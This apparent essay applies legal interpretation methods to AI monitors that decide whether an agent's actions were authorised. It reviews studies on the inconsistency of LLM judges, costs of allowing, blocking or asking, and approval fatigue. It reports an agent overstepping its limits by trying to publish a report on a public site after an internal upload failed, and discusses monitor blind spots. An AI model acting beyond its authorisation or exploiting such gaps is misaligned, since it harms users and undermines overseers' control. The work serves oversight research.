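| The response must... | No strategy | Narrow | Broad | Give every word effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
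| be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| minimise assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| show caution | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

Adding a strategy to a rule reduced disagreement in 55 of the 60 combinations of twelve strategies and five rules. Average disagreement fell from 0.67 to 0.58, which is still high. No strategy was best for every rule, so a developer would have to try them on its own rules. The broad strategy, for example, tied with one other as the most helpful for the rule on assumptions about the user but had no effect on the rule on human control.

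Some of the improvement may not come from the canons. One strategy has the judge give a repeated term the same meaning throughout. It cut the entropy of the rule about assumptions from 0.59 to 0.48, even though that rule has no repeated term. Every strategy came with a warning that rules can be ambiguous, and the warning may have caused part of the improvement. The experiment had no dummy strategy to separate the warning's effect from that of the canons.

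A strategy can also create disagreement among the models. For the rule about humanity's benefit, He and colleagues compared the average drop in entropy where the models had disagreed with the average rise where they had agreed. The drop was larger than the rise for only one strategy, the rule against surplusage.

### Can fewer strategies mean more disagreement?

Limiting the permitted strategies can increase entropy, because entropy depends on how evenly the verdicts divide, and a smaller group can divide more evenly than a larger one. He et al. argue that it can't, because it leaves fewer strategies to choose from. Suppose twelve reviewers each use a different strategy, and ten approve an agent's action while two object. The entropy is 0.65. If the developer keeps one of the ten and one of the two, the entropy rises to 1.

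The claim holds on average if the developer picks strategies at random. Only 20 of the 66 pairs of reviewers contain one from each side, so the average entropy of a pair is about 0.30. But a developer would choose deliberately, and might well keep one textualist and one purposivist for balance. In their appendix, He and colleagues list the narrow and broad strategies among the pairs that often drive disagreement. They also report that strategies added after the first four often lowered entropy, so removing those would have raised it.

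Keeping only one strategy and one model reduces the entropy to zero because it leaves a single verdict, but that verdict may still be wrong.

### Rewriting the rule

The other remedy resembles what a government agency does when it turns a vague statute into a detailed regulation. He and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, reword rules so that different readings would lead to the same verdict. A single model, Qwen2.5-32B, replaced the five earlier judges and used each of the twelve strategies in turn. The group chose the five rules on which the twelve readings disagreed most, and tried two methods.

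In the first method, the small model wrote ten versions of a rule at a time, and the group kept the one that caused the least disagreement. In the second, the group trained the small model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for agreement and, to a lesser extent, for staying close to the original wording. Seven people then checked whether the new rules still meant much the same as the old ones. The best versions, tested on the 5,000 conversations, all came from the second method. The table gives their wording in shortened form.

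| Original rule | Rewritten rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Don't promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Don't infringe them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Include nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimise overall threats to humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
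| Minimise long-term risks for humanity | Prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

If one of the twelve readings differs from the rest, the entropy is 0.41, the lowest value possible without unanimity. So after the rewriting, the readings must have been unanimous in at least three quarters of the conversations for the privacy rule, and in nearly nine tenths or more for the other rules.

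The first three rewrites replace a duty with a ban. A pancake recipe neither opposes nor condones torture, so the new rule is much easier to apply. It is also weaker, because it lets a chatbot stay silent when the old rule required it to object. Most of the checkers thought the meaning had largely stayed the same, but their average score was only 0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1.

The first method, whose main goal was agreement, turned the rule about long-term risks into a requirement that each response include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". Anyone can check a reply for a song, so the readings would rarely differ. Of the rules this method produced, the checkers accepted only its version of the privacy rule.

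A rule that divides the twelve strategies doesn't necessarily divide different models. The rules on torture and freedom of thought were among those on which the five models disagreed least, in 24% and 21% of conversations. The equality rule, which split the models almost every time, hardly divided the strategies. He and colleagues rewrote their rules for one judge and tested them on the same judge, so the large drops in the table don't show that a panel of different models would agree more.

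Entropy is also the same whether the readings agree on yes or on no. A judge could consistently fail nearly every ordinary reply under the last rule, because something like a pancake recipe does nothing to reduce long-term risks to humanity. He and colleagues acknowledge that greater consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended.

The same thing could happen with a company's policy for its agents. Monitors would probably agree more about how to apply "don't send customers' data outside the company" than "protect customers' data", because the first leaves much less room for interpretation. But under that more specific rule, they could all approve an agent that deleted the data.

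### Judge Newsom asks ChatGPT

Researchers can check whether a model reads ordinary words correctly by comparing its reading with how ordinary people understand them. American judges have become interested in this comparison because some of them now consult models.

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), a family's daughter was injured on a trampoline that a contractor had installed in the ground behind their house. The contractor's insurance covered claims arising from "landscaping". Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of that word and defended doing so in a separate opinion. He argued that models learn from a huge range of text, from novels to comment threads, and can therefore predict "how, in the main, ordinary people ordinarily use words and phrases in ordinary life".

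In a later case, about whether a gunman who threatens someone has "physically restrained" them, he described models more modestly, as an aid alongside dictionaries. *Extraordinary Meaning* (Miller, 2025) reports his response to the worry that a model words its reply differently each time. He suggested that whatever the replies have in common might be evidence of the ordinary meaning. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) summarizes supporters' further arguments that a model is inexpensive to consult and makes it harder for a judge to pick a dictionary that favors a particular outcome.

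*Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, by the linguists and lawyers Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, is the fullest reply to Newsom. It argues that Newsom misunderstood what a model's answer is based on. A model learns patterns in how people use "landscaping", but to answer a question about the word's meaning it must describe those patterns, which is a different skill. A fluent English speaker may likewise use "the" perfectly and be unable to explain it. The model may instead be repeating what people *say* about words in dictionaries and online forums. Waldon and colleagues also made small changes to Newsom's two questions and got the models to reach the opposite conclusions.

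Their argument about how models work is plausible but not decisive, because a judge or an overseer wouldn't much care where a model's verdicts came from if they reliably matched those of ordinary people. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), a critique by three legal scholars, separates the two questions that matter in practice, which are whether a model gives the same answer each time and whether that answer reflects what people understand.

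### Nine ways to ask about a trampoline

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested both. They put 138 invented insurance disputes to each of 15 models: eight versions of Llama 3, two each of OLMo 2 and Gemma, one Ministral, and OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4. An earlier study had collected answers on the same disputes from more than 1,300 Americans, about 30 for each dispute.

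The researchers worded the question in nine ways. They asked whether John was covered, "yes or no", then "no or yes". They also asked whether he was *not* covered, whether the model agreed or disagreed that he was (or wasn't) covered, and which of two options was right, with the options in both orders. The facts and the policy stayed the same, so a reliable model should have given the same verdict every time.

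A model did so in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. When "do you agree that John is covered" became "do you agree that John is not covered", the share of disputes that one large version of Llama judged covered changed by 46 percentage points. In the basic wording, two models answered "covered" for all 138 disputes, and another answered "not covered" for all of them.

The figure of 9 in 2,070 makes the better models look less consistent than they were. Some of the wordings would confuse anybody, such as asking whether you disagree that John is not covered, and a single inconsistent answer among the nine counted as a failure. GPT-4 gave the same verdict for at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. The people in the earlier study never saw the nine versions, so nobody knows how often rewording would have changed their answers.

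GPT-4 also matched the human majority most often, in 83% of the disputes, although the researchers had used the human answers to set its cutoff between yes and no. Always answering "covered" would have scored 61%. In one dispute that GPT-4 missed, a sculptor filled an upstairs bathtub with paint, and the tub cracked and paint ran through the floor. Her policy covered "escape of water" from an internal source. GPT-4 strongly favoured paying her, but only 17% of people agreed.

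Purushothama and colleagues think that a tool with one wrong answer in six is no use to a judge. Martínez found a similar rate on questions from decided American cases and drew the opposite conclusion. By their account, GPT-4 matched the majority of laypeople on 78% of his questions, and on 83% of those with a clear majority, and he judged this at least as good as the courts' own record. His comparison is more useful to someone choosing an overseer, because the alternative to a fallible model is a fallible person. But an average doesn't show which mistakes a model makes. It counts siding with 45% of people against 55%, which is hardly an error, the same as paying for a flood of paint, which clearly is one.

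Jonathan Choi, a law professor, also found this sensitivity to wording. He had Claude 3.5 paraphrase each of five contract disputes 2,000 times, then measured how strongly various models favoured one answer over the other. Their preferences varied considerably between paraphrases, across all the models and training methods he tried. Purushothama and colleagues point out that some of the paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so part of the variation may have been reasonable.

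Critics worry that a lawyer could keep rewording a question until the model gives the answer the lawyer wants. The risk is smaller with a monitor because its developer writes the question once. But the wording the monitor reads still varies, because the agent chooses how to write its commands and users describe the same wish in many ways. A developer could copy Purushothama's method by asking a monitor whether an action was authorised and, in a separate session, whether it was unauthorised. If the monitor answers yes to both, it can't be relied on to enforce the request.

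### Precedent and sympathy

Models also differ from human judges in what influences them. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to federal judges. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored how sympathetic the defendant seemed, as students had in the original experiment. The judges had done the opposite. Posner and Saran tried several kinds of prompt to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges, but none worked.

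The comparison includes only 31 judges, but GPT-4o's result is encouraging if the worry is that overseers will go easy on a well-meaning agent. Its tendency to follow precedent is less clearly helpful, because a user's approval of one deletion last week doesn't cover another today.

GPT-4o isn't representative of models in general, either. Rizner and Krzus (2025), in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, asked various models whether a party should break a contract when paying compensation would be cheaper than performing it. On identical facts, one model recommended breaking the contract 3.9% of the time and another 100%. Telling a model to act as an attorney made some model families more likely to recommend this and others less. The questions were about what to do rather than what words mean, but a monitor that has to weigh a user's limits against a task could acquire a similar tendency from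 its training.

### Are newer models steadier?

Most of the models in these experiments are old. The panel used by He and colleagues consisted of fairly small open models that answered without reasoning. Purushothama and colleagues chose models with little training beyond the basic stages, because Newsom's argument was about the value of training on a lot of text.

Reasoning seems to help with consistency. Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026) repeated the insurance experiment with GPT-5, using new human answers and fewer wordings. With reasoning on, GPT-5's verdicts were fairly steady when the question changed but still didn't track people's well. Schneider and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Speaking of Language*, similarly find the best commercial models less sensitive to wording than small ones but still capable of implausible answers. They suggest that a judge use a model to produce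 arguments for both sides and then assess the arguments personally. Schneider worked on nearly all of these critical studies, so they are not fully independent.

If steadiness has improved faster than accuracy, comparing a monitor's answers with one another will become a worse way to find its mistakes.

Models that judge other models' work can reach different judgments when an instruction is reworded. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 such models from six providers on 880 items, each with two instructions that had the same meaning but different wording. To account for ordinary randomness, it compared each model's agreement with itself across the two wordings to its agreement when given the identical instruction twice. Rewording reduced agreement on all four kinds of task, and on two of them the drop was large enough to matter in practice. Within one family, larger models weren't reliably more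 consistent than smaller ones.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked two judges ten questions 20 times each, under two prompts. Changing the prompt affected how often the judges contradicted themselves and reversed the majority verdict on several questions. It affected questions that were already borderline the most. Ten questions is a small sample, and the second prompt also told the judges to work step by step, so the wording alone may not explain the difference.

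*JudgeSense* also found that one judge seemed less sensitive to wording when it ran inside agent software than when the researchers called the model directly. This was because its answers to identical questions were so inconsistent inside the software that rewording the questions added little further inconsistency. A developer should therefore test a monitor in the software where it will run, and put the same question to it several times before rewording it.

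## When in doubt, should the overseer allow, block or ask?

An overseer that can't tell whether a user consented to an action can allow it, block it or ask. The example of the reversed backup rule covered only the downsides of allowing and blocking. Asking interrupts the user, and it only helps if the user reads the question properly.

### Putting a price on each choice

Let p be the probability that the user did not authorise the action. Suppose that wrongly allowing an action costs 100, wrongly blocking one costs 5 and asking costs 1. The figures are invented, and only their proportions matter. If the user always answers correctly, the average costs are:

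- allow: 100p
- block: 5(1 − p)
- ask: 1

Allowing has the lowest expected loss when p is below 1%, asking when p is between 1% and 80%, and blocking when p is above 80%. The 1% threshold falls as the potential harm rises. If the action might destroy the only copy of something, a loss of 10,000, the overseer should ask once p passes 0.01%. If the user could undo the action in a minute, a loss of 2, the overseer should allow it even when p is nearly 50%.

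Now suppose that users wrongly approve half of the bad requests they see. Asking then costs 1 + 50p, because half of the unauthorised actions go ahead anyway, and it is the cheapest choice only when p is between 2% and about 7%. More generally, if users catch a share c of the bad requests, asking costs 1 + 100(1 − c)p, and it is cheapest when

1/(100c) < p < 4/(105 − 100c)

| Share of bad requests that users catch | Asking is cheapest when p is |
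|---|---|
| 100% | 1% to 80% |
| 50% | 2% to 7.3% |
| 25% | 4% to 5% |
| 21% or less | never |

In the last row, the overseer should allow an action if p is below about 4.8% and block it otherwise. (All this assumes that users never refuse an action they did want, which is generous to asking.)

### Do users read what they approve?

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accept 93% of its permission prompts, and by August the figure was 97%. The company blames approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention after seeing many prompts. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, because most prompts concern harmless commands and a careful user would also approve nearly all of them.

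An experiment that Anthropic published in August is better evidence. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. (Approving it never ran anything dangerous.)

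The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode's monitor blocked 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% once they had seen 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's rate stayed the same.

Given the costs above, asking people like these would never be worthwhile, even at the start of a session. Having them check the monitor's work would also add little, since they caught only six of the 116 commands it let through.

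The testers had no project of their own to lose, and people guarding their own files may read prompts more carefully. The commands were also plainly dangerous, so the experiment measured whether people read a prompt at all. It did not test whether they can settle an unclear case, which is what an overseer in doubt needs to know. People may judge unclear cases better if the question gets their attention.

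The kind of question may matter. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual prompts. A user may reject a plan just because they'd prefer a different design, so 39% isn't the rate at which users catch mistakes, but it suggests that they read the plans. A question like "Should I delete the branches on the server as well as the ones on your machine?" will probably get a more considered answer than a raw command with an approval button.

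If the fall from 17% to 5% is typical, each question also makes the next one less useful. Too many may lead users to turn the questions off. By Anthropic's count, 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for operating-system commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

### Five wrong blocks for each right one

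Most of an agent's actions are fine, which affects how a monitor's record looks to the user. Suppose one action in a thousand goes further than the user authorised, though the true rate is unknown and surely varies with the work. The March version of Claude Code's monitor missed 17% of overreaching actions and wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless ones.

Out of 100,000 actions, 100 would overreach, and the monitor would stop 83 of them. It would also stop about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones, or roughly five wrong blocks for each correct one. If one in a hundred actions overreached, correct blocks would outnumber wrong ones by about two to one. If one in ten thousand did, wrong blocks would outnumber correct ones by nearly fifty to one.

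A user who sees five wrong blocks in six may decide that the monitor is useless. At the costs used earlier, it still saves a lot:

| Policy, over 100,000 actions | Overreaching actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow everything | 100 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Use the full monitor | 17 | 400 | 3,700 |
| Use only its fast first pass | 7 | 8,500 | about 43,000 |
| Ask about everything, with perfect answers | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |

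Of the options that don't interrupt the user, the fast pass catches the most overreach, but it does worse overall than having no monitor. It would do better than the full monitor only if more than about 4% of actions overreached. A developer who doesn't know roughly how common overreach is can't tell whether the fast pass or the full monitor is better.

When the full monitor flags an action, the chance that the action overreaches is 83 in 483, or about 17%. The overseer should ask the user about such an action if the user always answers correctly. If the user would wrongly approve half of the overreaching actions, the overseer should block the action without asking.

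The cost of a wrong block may also be lower than 5. Anthropic says that a wrong block normally leads to a single retry, because the agent usually finds another way. If the cost is 0.5, half that of a question, then asking never has the lowest expected cost, and the overseer should block whenever p is above about 0.5%. This supports Claude Code's practice of blocking first and turning to the user only after repeated blocks. That practice doesn't work when the blocked action is the task itself. If the user asked for a deletion and the overseer blocks it at midnight, the agent has no other way to do the task, and a night's work is lost.

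### Courts that referred their doubts to the legislature

French courts once had to ask the legislature what a law meant when they kept disagreeing about it. In 1790 the National Assembly created a court to quash judgments that broke the law. If that court quashed two judgments in a case and a third court ruled the same way again, the legislature had to interpret the law, under a procedure known as the *référé législatif*. This history comes from a Belgian bill of 1844, the Chambre des Représentants' *Projet de loi modifiant les articles 23, 24 et 25*.

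French judges also referred questions on their own initiative when they found a law missing or obscure. Some criminal courts kept accused people in prison while waiting for a new law, according to Azéma in *La place et le rôle de la jurisprudence de l'ancien droit*. From 1793 the highest court annulled such decisions.

In their 1801 *Preliminary Address on the First Draft of the Civil Code*, Portalis, Tronchet and the other drafters of France's Civil Code argued against referring cases to the legislature. They said that referral caused disastrous delays, and that a law made to settle an existing dispute would be retroactive and often look biased. They also said it would bury the legislature in details, so that private interests distracted it "at every turn, from the general interest of society". Article 4 of the finished Code let the state prosecute a judge who refused to decide a case because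 the law was silent or inadequate. An 1837 law then removed the need to ask the legislature by making the highest court's reading of the law binding on the lower court that had to finish a case after the highest court had quashed two judgments in it.

Belgium went back to compulsory referral in 1832, and its government asked to abolish the practice twelve years later. A case had to wait until three branches of the legislature agreed on an interpretation, and the legislature had passed only one interpretive law in that time. Cases on some questions had stopped completely. The state was also sometimes both judge and party in the same case.

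Much of this doesn't apply to an agent's user, who can answer in seconds without anyone else's agreement and isn't taking sides in someone else's dispute. Delay matters only when the user is away. But the point about details does apply to approval fatigue. Just as a legislature that had to settle every doubtful case would have had no attention left for making good laws, a user who has to approve every command stops reading them.

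The Belgian government proposed letting the courts settle ordinary disagreements and reserving legislative interpretation for laws that were truly obscure or disagreements too serious to leave alone. An overseer could similarly decide routine doubts itself and ask only when a request is unclear on a point that matters.

### Defaults that make the principal answer

American courts apply the rule of lenity, which resolves doubt in favour of the accused, if a criminal statute is still unclear after they have tried their other methods of interpretation. Portalis and colleagues had a similar rule in mind when they wrote that a lawmaker must not strike without warning. They added that a judge must decide a civil dispute even without a law, because the dispute has to end, whereas the state can leave a citizen alone if no law forbids what the citizen did.

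Applied directly to an agent, lenity would let doubtful actions through, which seems wrong because a block doesn't punish the agent. Another explanation of lenity applies better to agents. *Preference-Eliciting Statutory Default Rules* (Elhauge, 2002) notes that many canons run against what the legislature probably wanted, and explains some of them as ways to provoke the legislature into saying what it does want. If a court reads a criminal law too narrowly, prosecutors can press for an amendment and may well get one, whereas hardly anyone will lobby for the people imprisoned under too broad a reading.

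Elhauge (2008), in *Statutory Default Rules*, gives the example of *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), in which the U.S. Supreme Court interpreted the law in favour of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. Congress soon overrode the decision with a new statute, which made its wishes clear. Elhauge thinks anyone could have predicted the override.

A block can work like this for an agent. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a user wants some old product photos deleted. If the agent deletes them wrongly, the user notices and restores them 20% of the time. If the overseer blocks the deletion wrongly, the user sees that the photos are still there and says so 90% of the time. The chance that things end up as the user wanted is

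allow: 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 68%
block: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 94%

So the overseer should block the deletion even though the user probably wanted it. If the user were 95% likely to have wanted it, allowing it would do better (96% against about 91%). Elhauge limits his theory in the same way, saying that a court should rule against the legislature's likely wishes only if it is quite unsure of them and one ruling is much more likely than the other to get a response.

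Legislatures don't respond reliably. Congress reacted quickly to *Hamdan* but took four years to correct "not less than 7 days" in the class action law. A court can't safely treat silence as approval, since Congress may not have noticed the case. Users are probably similar. They notice when a task hasn't finished, but the experienced users whom Mittal and colleagues surveyed thought the most serious failures were the hardest to notice. This is a reason to block serious actions by default, as long as the user will be back in time to object.

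A default can also change how people write. In *Foreword*, Eskridge and Frickey (1994) describe the canons as ground rules, and legislators who know these rules can draft with them in mind. A user who has learnt that the monitor always blocks force-pushes unless the request mentions them will start to mention them. But users can only learn a default if it stays the same from one session to the next.

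Sometimes a compromise is better than allowing, blocking or asking. In another of Elhauge's examples, a statute has three plausible readings, with a 40% chance that the legislature favoured the right-wing one, 35% the left-wing one and 25% the moderate one. The moderate reading is the least likely to be correct, but it is at most one step from what the legislature wanted. If each step counts as an error of 1, the average error is 0.75 for the moderate reading, 0.95 for the right-wing one and 1.05 for the left-wing one.

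The product photos might have a middle option of this kind. The user may have wanted them deleted, archived or hidden from the website. Archiving them is the safest guess, even if few users would have asked for that. Even a monitor that can only approve or refuse the agent's proposal can block the deletion and suggest archiving instead.

### Keeping the answers

Robespierre wanted to erase the word *jurisprudence*, meaning law made by court decisions, from the French language. He thought that a country with a constitution and legislation needed no other law. Portalis and his colleagues instead left the many questions that no code could foresee to a tradition of rulings. They considered it fortunate that this tradition obliges judges to "judge today as one judged yesterday".

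Even judges who care most about the text rely on earlier rulings. *Is Textualism at War with Statutory Precedent?* finds that prominent textualists on the Supreme Court often use past cases to establish the plain meaning of a word or phrase. *Bostock* is one of its many examples.

Asking is more worthwhile if the overseer keeps a record of the answers and reuses them. If one answer settles twenty later cases, the penalty for asking falls from 1 to 0.05 per case. Asking is then the best choice for any p from 0.05% to 99%, provided the user answers correctly. So if the phrase "clean up" comes up every week, it is worth interrupting the user to find out whether it ever includes the remote server, but it isn't worth interrupting them about a single temporary file.

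The record has to include the user's reason for agreeing. Before the Revolution, French courts gave no reasons for their decisions and rarely released them to outsiders. Lawyers and judges had still published about 118 collections of rulings by 1789, and Azéma describes how they replaced the missing reasons with arguments that lawyers could make for each result. Similarly, if a log contains only "deletion approved", a later monitor can't tell whether the user approved deletions generally or agreed to this one because the files were backed up.

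Users also make their own precedents too broad. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule to allow certain commands without a prompt. Nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. An overseer that proposed the wording of each new rule could keep the rule closer to what the user had just agreed to.

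### Should a fallible overseer keep to the words?

Textualists and purposivists often argue about which method is right in principle. Sunstein and Vermeule (2003), in *Interpretation and Institutions*, thought this was mostly futile. A court can't work out what "cause cancer" means in a statute from a general theory of democracy or interpretation, so they preferred to ask how well actual judges would carry out each method. Frederick Schauer has defended plain wording on similar grounds. Following a rule's words will sometimes give a bad result, but it may still be worthwhile if the people applying the rule would make more mistakes when free to consider its purpose.

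Suppose following the plain words gives the wrong answer in 50 out of 1,000 requests. A monitor that also considers purpose corrects 40 of those but gets 8% of the other 950 wrong. It makes 86 mistakes, compared with 50 for a monitor that follows only the words. If it got only 2% of the other 950 wrong, it would make 29 mistakes. With these figures, considering purpose reduces mistakes as long as it introduces errors in fewer than about 4% of the cases that the monitor would get right by following the words alone.

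Sunstein and Vermeule both argued that whether judges should keep to the text depends on the institution, but only Vermeule argued that American law should become more formalist. In *Reply*, Richard Posner agreed that interpreters should take institutions into account but called the point obvious, denied that earlier scholars had neglected it, and complained that Sunstein and Vermeule offered no feasible way to study it better.

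His complaint about method is stronger against courts than against monitors, because a developer can run the same thousand recorded actions past a monitor under two sets of instructions and count the mistakes, while nobody can rerun a century of cases with judges who think differently. The evidence so far favours keeping to the plain words of a request, at least on consent, where most of the errors by Claude Code's monitor came from reading more permission into vague requests than they gave.

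The usual reply is that literal readers fail when something happens that the author didn't foresee. Portalis and colleagues wrote that thousands of unexpected questions arise as soon as a legal code is finished, and agents raise many too. In one case at Anthropic, after a report failed to upload to an internal drive, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. A monitor literally applying a rule against emailing reports to outsiders would have found nothing wrong, because the rule doesn't mention publishing.

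But the same monitor could have stopped the agent by reading the *request* literally, since permission to upload to an internal drive doesn't cover a public site. Reading literally allows unforeseen actions when the text is a ban, but blocks them when the text is a permission. A monitor that is bad at judging purpose is therefore safer if it holds the agent to what the user asked for than if it relies on a list of forbidden acts. It should do this only for actions that could cause serious harm, or it will block as many ordinary steps as the fast pass did.

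This matters most when the monitor is weaker than the agent. In March, Claude Code's monitor ran on Sonnet 4.6, while users could choose the larger Opus 4.6 as the agent. A weaker monitor may not be able to tell a good reason from a merely plausible one, so it should keep to the user's words when deciding what they consented to. Those words are less help if the monitor can't work out what a complicated script would do. In that case, it should treat the risk as high and make the agent break the script into steps simple enough to check.

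A monitor stronger than the agent can make more use of purpose, because it is more likely to stay under the 4% limit. It should probably start with cases where purpose is a reason to hold back, such as keeping the log of an outage still under investigation, since a mistake there only causes a delay. But extra ability won't give it information that only the user has. Even a very good monitor can't tell from the words "clean up old branches" whether a colleague still needs one of them, so it has as much reason to ask as a weak one.
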